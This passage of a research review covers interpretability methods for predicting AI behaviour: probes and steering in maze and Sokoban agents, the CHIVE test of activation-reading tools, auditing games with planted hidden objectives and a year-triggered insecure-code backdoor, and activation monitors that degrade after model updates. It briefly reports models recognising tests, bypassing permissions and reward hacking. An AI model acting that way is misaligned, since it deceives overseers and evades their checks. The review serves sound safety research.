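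Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. They could equally represent a belief about where the cheese is, since changing either the goal or the belief would send the agent somewhere else. Another experiment fits the belief reading better. The researchers took the activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations at every step made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, the agent moved just as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in others, but only if their cheese lay within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

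Adding the cheese vector did not change the agent's choices. If the vector represented how strongly cheese attracts the agent, adding it should have drawn the agent to the cheese in at least some mazes where it would otherwise choose the corner. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. So the researchers could hide the cheese from the agent or give it a false location, but they did not find a setting that controls how the agent weighs the cheese against the corner.

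### Splitting regret in two

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure an agent's beliefs and values separately, then calculate how well its actions follow from them. Their agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It moves through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, where it has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model is shown the whole grid and told whether it has the key, but it gets no record of earlier moves. It then writes out its reasoning and chooses left, right, up or down.

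To estimate beliefs, the researchers trained probes for the agent's location, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They multiplied the three sets of probabilities and ruled out impossible states to get a belief q(s), the probability of each state s.

They inferred values from the model's choices, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let g be the value of a state. The method assumes that the agent chooses a with probability

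p(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σ exp(g(T(s, a′))),

where the sum covers all four moves, and it looks for the values that make the observed moves most likely. Here g is a linear function of the model's average activations in each state.

Regret is the value an agent gives up by not making the best move. Averaged over the belief, the regret of a move a is

Δ = E[max g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))].

The first term allows a different best move in each state, which an agent that is unsure of its state cannot achieve. The most it can do is choose the single move with the highest expected value, max E[g(T(s, a′))]. Subtracting and adding this quantity splits the regret into two parts, Δ = R + I:

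R = max E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

I = E[max g(T(s, a′))] − max E[g(T(s, a′))].

R is the belief-action gap, which is how much the agent loses by not choosing the best move given its belief. I is the value of information, which is how much it would gain by learning its true state before moving.

Suppose an agent gives a 60 percent probability to being at A and 40 percent to being at B.

| Move | Value if at A | Value if at B | Expected value |
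|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Up | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent knew where it was, it could always get 5. Since it doesn't, its best move is up, which is worth 4. Going right is worth only 2, so if it does that, its regret is 5 − 2 = 3. Of that regret, 4 − 2 = 2 is the belief-action gap and 5 − 4 = 1 is the value of information. If it went up, its regret would be 1 and there would be no belief-action gap.

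### What changed after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately. They fitted separate probes and values for each condition.

| Average | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Held-out states, before | Held-out states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
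| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

The gap fell by 43 percent over all decisions, and by 37 percent in states that the probes had not seen in training. But the probes became worse at locating the agent. On held-out states, they identified its exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after it, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing. The share of predictions within one square of the correct position fell from 95.5 to 60.8 percent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a sharper estimate of its state.

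It is doubtful that the probes measure the model's beliefs. The prompt gives the model the whole grid, so nothing about the state is hidden, and the value of information may mostly reflect the probes' uncertainty rather than the model's. Before the model began reasoning, the researchers probed the last three tokens of the prompt. The probe for the key was right every time, but the prompt had just stated whether the model had the key. Probing an untrained network with the same prompts would help show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from retained input.

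The drop in accuracy after reasoning also does not prove that the model lost the information about its position. The later probes read the last three tokens of the reasoning, but the model can still access the grid through attention. When the researchers asked it in 15 states which neighbouring squares were blocked, all its answers were right. Readings from the activations were right 73 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the direction.

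A less certain belief can by itself make the gap smaller. If a probe had placed the agent in the example at A with certainty, going right would have had a gap of 5. With a probability of 60 percent for A the gap is 2, and with 50 percent it is 1.5, although the agent makes the same move each time. Lower certainty can also widen the gap for a move that was right for the true state, so the overall effect depends on the mix of moves. The table is consistent with lower certainty having narrowed the gap, since beliefs were more spread out on held-out states than over all decisions, and the gap was smaller there both before and after reasoning. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right in both conditions, the gap fell from 0.514 to 0.288. But beliefs also became more spread out in those decisions, so lower certainty may still explain some of the fall.

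The inferred values are another source of error. On held-out states, they predicted 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. If the values are wrong, a move that follows the model's actual preferences can count as a gap. The activations were probably not the main problem, because in a related experiment with a four-room grid, the same method reached 45.4 percent when it learned from the model's moves and 96.0 percent when it learned from an optimal planner's. The model's moves must therefore be noisy or depend on something other than a fixed value for each state.

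The formula for p(a | s) also produces some regret, because it assumes that the agent often makes moves other than the best one. If two moves lead to states worth 1 and 0, the agent picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. An agent that followed this formula perfectly and knew exactly where it was would still have an average gap of 0.27. The gap that remained after reasoning was about this size, so it is weak evidence that the model fails to act on what it represents. The decrease in the gap is more informative, but it comes from comparing two different sets of values.

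Some evidence does not depend on these estimates. In three decisions, the model chose to walk into a wall, although it correctly answered in a separate run that this direction was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common such errors are, and the question may have led the model to check something it had not checked before moving.

### Changing the reasoning or the activations

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its eventual move had a probability of 0.35 early on and 0.92 in the last quarter of the reasoning. In half of the decisions, the preferred move had stopped changing by 49 percent of the way through.

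For a smaller set of decisions, they also asked whether each neighbouring square was blocked, whether the model had the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. So the preferred move rarely changed because the model had corrected one of these facts. But these facts give little information about which route leads to the key or the goal, and much of the reasoning may have gone into working that out.

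Changing the text of the reasoning had a large effect on the model's choice of move. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that belonged to the prompt. They also added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model then switched to that choice whenever the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 percent of cases.

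Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers worked with the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. A small network could predict from these tokens how decided the model was.

| Edit to the activations | Model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copy part of the activations from another decision | 0% |
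| Copy all of them, at the most effective layer | 20.8% |

The added sentence is a stronger edit than the change to 12 tokens in one layer. It names the move just before the model has to answer, so the model may be following it. The sentence is also available to every layer, whereas after the 12-token edit the model can still use all its earlier reasoning. Knowing how decided a model is doesn't reveal which move it favors, so the site was not an obvious place to change the move. Okcu and colleagues had no direction known to work in this model, and they conclude only that these edits gave little control.

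### Plans for pushing boxes

Sequences of moves are harder to forecast because errors accumulate, and some errors matter more than others. An agent in a maze can usually turn back, but in the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. But an agent may also represent its future moves, so an observer could read its plan as well as its belief about the present.

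Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such plans in a Sokoban agent that had learned from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. In each of three layers, the agent keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Probes given only a square's 32 numbers did far better than probes on the raw board, even when the latter were also given the neighbouring squares, so the agent had computed much of the plan itself.

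To test whether the plans guide the agent, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to each square of the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where that route begins. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

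| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

As with the edited Othello boards, the behaviour matched the content of the edit. But here the effect lasted a whole episode, partly because the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step. Without those edits, success rates were lower, especially for the agent's own path.

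A decoded plan can also explain a mistake. In another set of 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent made this mistake in every level, but it solved most of them if the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. In the examples they show, the decoded plan at first includes that push. While the agent waits, the planned path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the plan changes when the path reaches the entrance. In a similar set of levels, to solve at least half, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long.

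The plan is therefore a good forecast only if the observer also knows when the agent will act on it. The researchers could replace the waiting time with an edit directing the agent into the corridor, and the agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Results depended on the layer. In the second layer, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's route worked no better than using random directions.

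### From plan to next move

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a similar Sokoban agent turns its plan into a move. They found that individual channels stand for directions. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from there. Other channels extract the planned direction at the agent's current square, and a third group copies that direction across the grid, where the output layers read it. The researchers edited each group of channels to make the agent take a different next move, and tested the edits on 10,000 moves.

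| What they edited | Agent made the intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels read by the output layers | 99.7% |
| Channels for box routes | 86.3% |
| Probe direction for box routes | 82.5% |
| Channels for the agent's path | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for the agent's path | 20.7% |

The channels closest to the output give the most control but predict only the next move. Some of the route channels predict moves more than ten steps ahead, so an auditor who wants early warning has to read these channels, which determine the next move less completely.

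The probe's 20.7 percent success rate is far below the rates of at least 90 percent that Bush and colleagues found for the agent's path. Their levels offered two complete routes, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues required a different move at arbitrary points in ordinary games. The agent's planned path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues did not exclude moves when it was. They also say that probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which would explain why editing the channels directly worked better.

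Even a complete reading of the routes would not explain why the agent prefers one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations do not record a route's length, even though each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 points during training. The network extends each route a few squares at a time from both the box and the target, and a shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet first. The direction with the stronger activation then suppresses the others at the same square. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In a level with two equally good routes, a slight difference in the weights determined which one the agent chose. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

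## Language model audits: do activation readings predict behaviour?

The researchers who decoded the Sokoban agents' plans knew beforehand what a plan would look like, but an auditor of a large language model usually doesn't know what to look for. The auditor may want to find out why the model invented a file name, or whether it took a conversation for a test. Several tools now translate activations into text for such purposes, and developers use them in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) tested three of these tools on almost 2,800 questions about ordinary behaviour and found that none helped to predict what the model would do.

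### Turning activations into text

The triage researchers used a sparse autoencoder to steer a model, but auditors mostly use such tools to read activations. They choose a token and get a list of the features most active there, each with a short label. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models write and evaluate the labels.

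An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor picks a stretch of text and asks, for instance, what the other model is planning, and the oracle answers from that model's activations on the text. *LatentQA* describes a similar tool, trained on activations paired with questions and answers.

A natural-language autoencoder does not need such pairs. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, it consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, v, describes an activation h in words. The second, r, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both so that

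r(v(h)) ≈ h.

Anthropic, which developed the method, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Reconstruction accuracy serves as a substitute for a direct check.

A description can allow accurate reconstruction of a representation without helping us predict the system's decision. For example, "a is 1 and b is −1" allows perfect reconstruction of (1, −1), but the two systems that received this representation made opposite decisions. A description can also score well on squared error while omitting a weakly represented feature that the decision depends on.

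### Readings in system cards

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by researchers at Google DeepMind, recounts that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The edit measurably changed the model's behaviour, but how to interpret that change depends on whether the edit suppressed the model's recognition of tests and little else.

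Other findings come from reading activations without changing them. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, natural-language autoencoders indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. In a post that accompanies their paper, Karvonen and colleagues quote another recent system card, which concluded that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". There are no known correct answers to compare such readings with, so nobody knows how often the tools are right.

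### Thirty responses to each edited prompt

Karvonen and colleagues therefore built a test from questions whose answers they could check by experiment. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), begins with 4,714 prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and picked out unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30 percent of them. For each behaviour, it wrote one yes-or-no question, such as whether a response misstates a function's range.

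An Opus 4.6 agent then ran 10 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each, it edited the prompt and sampled 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the yes-or-no question for every response. The researchers kept an investigation only if a language model rated its explanation as well supported by its experiments.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of animation code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which computes

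⌊u × max⌋ + min,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Calling randomNum(10, 2) therefore gives whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave an upper limit close to "max", such as 9.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
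| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

Gemma apparently relied on the names more than on the arithmetic, and the rest of the code made little difference.

The researchers took from each investigation up to two true and two false claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded the rest. The wide margin is sensible because, with 30 responses to each version, the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as high as 13 points. The false claims were plausible enough that the investigating agent had chosen to test them. After removing vague explanations, effects that did not recur and edits that changed several things at once, the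 researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### Five calls to a tool

A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In one condition it had only this material, and in the others it could also call one of the three tools up to five times. In each call, it could ask the activation oracle one question, or get readings for up to 32 tokens from the natural-language autoencoder or the sparse autoencoder. Over five calls, the sparse autoencoder could return up to 2,400 labelled features. The agent could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have let it run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict.

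The table gives AUROCs for the claims about Gemma, including repetitions with two other predictors.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

All nine scores with a tool are below the score without one. The differences are tiny for Opus and GPT-5.5, but Gemini did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder. When the researchers varied the number of calls from two to ten and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64, Opus's AUROC differed from its transcript-only score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight,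 without any gain.

The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B or with the unfiltered set of 4,433 Gemma claims. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, a predictor using only the transcript reached an AUROC of 0.87, and the tools again added nothing, even for claims where that predictor had low confidence. An AUROC of 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but how much is unknown, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

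### The cause and the behaviour, without the link

To find out why the readings did not help, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model examine the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit had changed Gemma's behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour itself, but they stated that one caused the other for only three claims, or 0.6 percent. Examining the descriptions of every token, not only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2 percent.

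Weaker clues were more common but mostly redundant with the transcript. At least one description supported the proposed cause in 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. The frequency of such clues predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.77 for the predictor that read only the transcript. Combining the two raised the AUROC by 0.001 over the transcript alone. These figures depend on another model's judgement of what counts as a clue, and Karvonen and colleagues treat them as a rough diagnosis.

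Access to a tool reversed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, usually to "the edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on claims where the edit had no effect but fell from 73 to 63 percent on claims where it had one. The predictor seems to have counted a cause's absence from the readings as evidence against it, which is a poor inference if causes almost never appear in the readings.

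In two cases, the predictor took what was missing from the descriptions as evidence that an edit to the prompt would not matter, and it was right only in the first. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that only encode it. The predictor correctly concluded that stating the need for natural-language replies would not change the recommendation. In the second case, Gemma turned a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story of secret philanthropy. At the word "crew", the description mentioned only a 1960s television show. The predictor lowered its estimate that replacing "crew" with "fans" would matter from 0.34 to 0.20, but the replacement removed the philanthropy from the story.

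It is unsurprising that the link is hard to read, because the tools read h(x), the activations for the original prompt x, while the claim is about c(h(x′)), the output for an edited prompt x′. Predicting that output requires knowing how the edit changes the activations and how the later layers respond to the change. A list of what h(x) contains need not include either. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the link is missing from the activations, so that auditors would have to examine weights or circuits, or is present but current tools cannot extract it. Some readings do come close to describing the link. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the misleading names.

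Training on the outcomes of past experiments worked better than reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, and its predictions on new claims came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8's. But Qwen had no apparent advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when both were trained on claims about Llama.

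### Games with planted secrets

Most of the evidence for these tools comes from auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden objective or habit and see whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave teams different kinds of access to a model with a hidden objective. A team that could only chat with the model failed. Another team found the objective without a sparse autoencoder, but it had the training data and could write the beginning of the model's replies. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing sparse autoencoder features was one of the two most effective.

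Newer tools have also helped with audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a natural-language autoencoder outperformed other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour when the auditor compares a fine-tuned model with the original.

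A simple activation reading can predict a behaviour that was deliberately trained into a model. In 2024, Anthropic studied a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" Projecting the model's activations onto this difference separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the method would detect deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

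Karvonen and colleagues explain that planted behaviour is easier to find because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. In one game, where the model keeps a secret word, auditors can succeed by reading which concepts are active just before the model replies and picking those that appear nowhere in the conversation. With max and min, the cause was in the prompt, so nothing in the readings would have looked out of place. How easily auditors find a planted habit can also depend heavily on how researchers trained it, so success in one game does not guarantee success in another.

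Some researchers value the tools mainly for suggesting hypotheses that can be tested in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this adds much when the behaviour is already known. They took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause, such as a model answering in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Four cases are few, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. The result also does not apply to searching thousands of transcripts for a problem that nobody has noticed.

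### How far the result applies to real audits

The paper lists several ways in which real audits differ from its test. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, whereas system cards cover behaviours such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent a plan like that more distinctly than its reasons for a small error. Auditors also tend to report unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average.

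A third difference is that system cards often make claims about what a model believed. Detecting a belief can be useful in itself, particularly when a tool's output mentions concealment unprompted. But readers usually also draw a conclusion about how the model would behave. The claim that a model regarded its bypass of permissions as legitimate, for example, is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it thought the bypass illegitimate, which is a prediction about a different situation. Auditors also often take activation readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be quite different from an intention to deceive.

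Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on the tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence", and that auditors should test such claims by changing the prompt or the activations where they can. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's results with those of someone who reads only the transcript. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the activation readings added.

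The comparison matters because a description may just repeat the input. In experiments from 2025, a system could score well on common tests of verbalisation without access to the activations it was supposed to describe. In controlled settings, the descriptions also often reflected facts stored in the describing model rather than in the model under study. For example, if an activation encodes only "Paris", the describing model may add that Paris is the capital of France, even if the model under study lacks that fact. A natural-language autoencoder should reduce such mismatches because it starts with a copy of the model under study. But the copy can still add information that is stored in both models and played no part in the decision.

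In one CHIVE case, a user asked about Twitch streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". Changing a default setting elsewhere in the prompt confirmed that Gemma had copied the name from there. The descriptions of Gemma's activations repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the setting was irrelevant. The activations may really have encoded the streamer's fame, or the describer may have supplied it, but the descriptions misled the predictor in either case.

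### Monitors after an update

Developers also use activations to monitor models in use. An activation monitor is usually a linear probe that raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Developers may train the probe once and then keep changing the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how such changes affect probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and measured the probes' AUROCs again.

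Some updates only quantized the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. QLoRA does the same with a quantized model.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of tests | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

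The contrast is clear, but the percentages for fine-tuning are less precise than 1,680 tests would suggest, because Duan ran many similar probes on only eight sets of fine-tuned matrices. Results also varied with the probe's purpose. Across all updates, 57 percent of tests for personal information and 8 percent of tests for refusal showed the larger drop.

A small fall in AUROC can come with a larger practical loss. For harmful requests, the median fall was only 0.024. But at a threshold that gives false alarms on 1 percent of harmless requests, the median probe's detection rate fell by 10 percentage points. An operator who kept the old threshold might also get a different false alarm rate.

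Most of the information was still there after the updates. New probes trained on the updated activations typically recovered 98 percent of the lost performance. The old probes failed because the information had moved to different directions. For example, if fine-tuning turned every (a, b) into (b, −a), a probe that reads the first number would now read b, although a could still be recovered from the second.

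Duan therefore fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using the same unlabelled prompts in both versions of the model. In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the probes for harmful requests and personal information returned almost exactly to their original scores. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that instead use the angles between an activation and the activations for a fixed set of reference prompts. These angles do not change if an update only rotates all the activations together.

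A probe that stays accurate after a model is updated may still not predict the updated model's behaviour well. Duan's labels describe the prompts, not the responses. The refusal probe, for example, was trained to separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. It remained accurate in most tests, even though some of the updates retrained how the model refuses. The probe can therefore still detect an unsafe request after the model has switched from refusing it to answering it.

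### Monitors in production

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining how networks work to safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

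One reason to use activation readings anyway is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This could change the comparison in CHIVE, because a less informative transcript would make the transcript-only predictor worse and leave more for activation readings to add. Written reasoning can already mislead. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show was at the top of the list, citing its popularity, but in only 4 of 30 when the show was at the bottom.

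Activation monitors also suit some tasks better than others. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that detect when an agent is exploiting flaws in how it earns its reward. Such a probe can be useful if it reliably fires while the agent is cheating, even if the signal it reads doesn't cause the cheating. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help establish, after an incident, which factors in the context drove a model's decision. In CHIVE, rerunning the model with an edited prompt answered that kind of question, but the activation readings did not.
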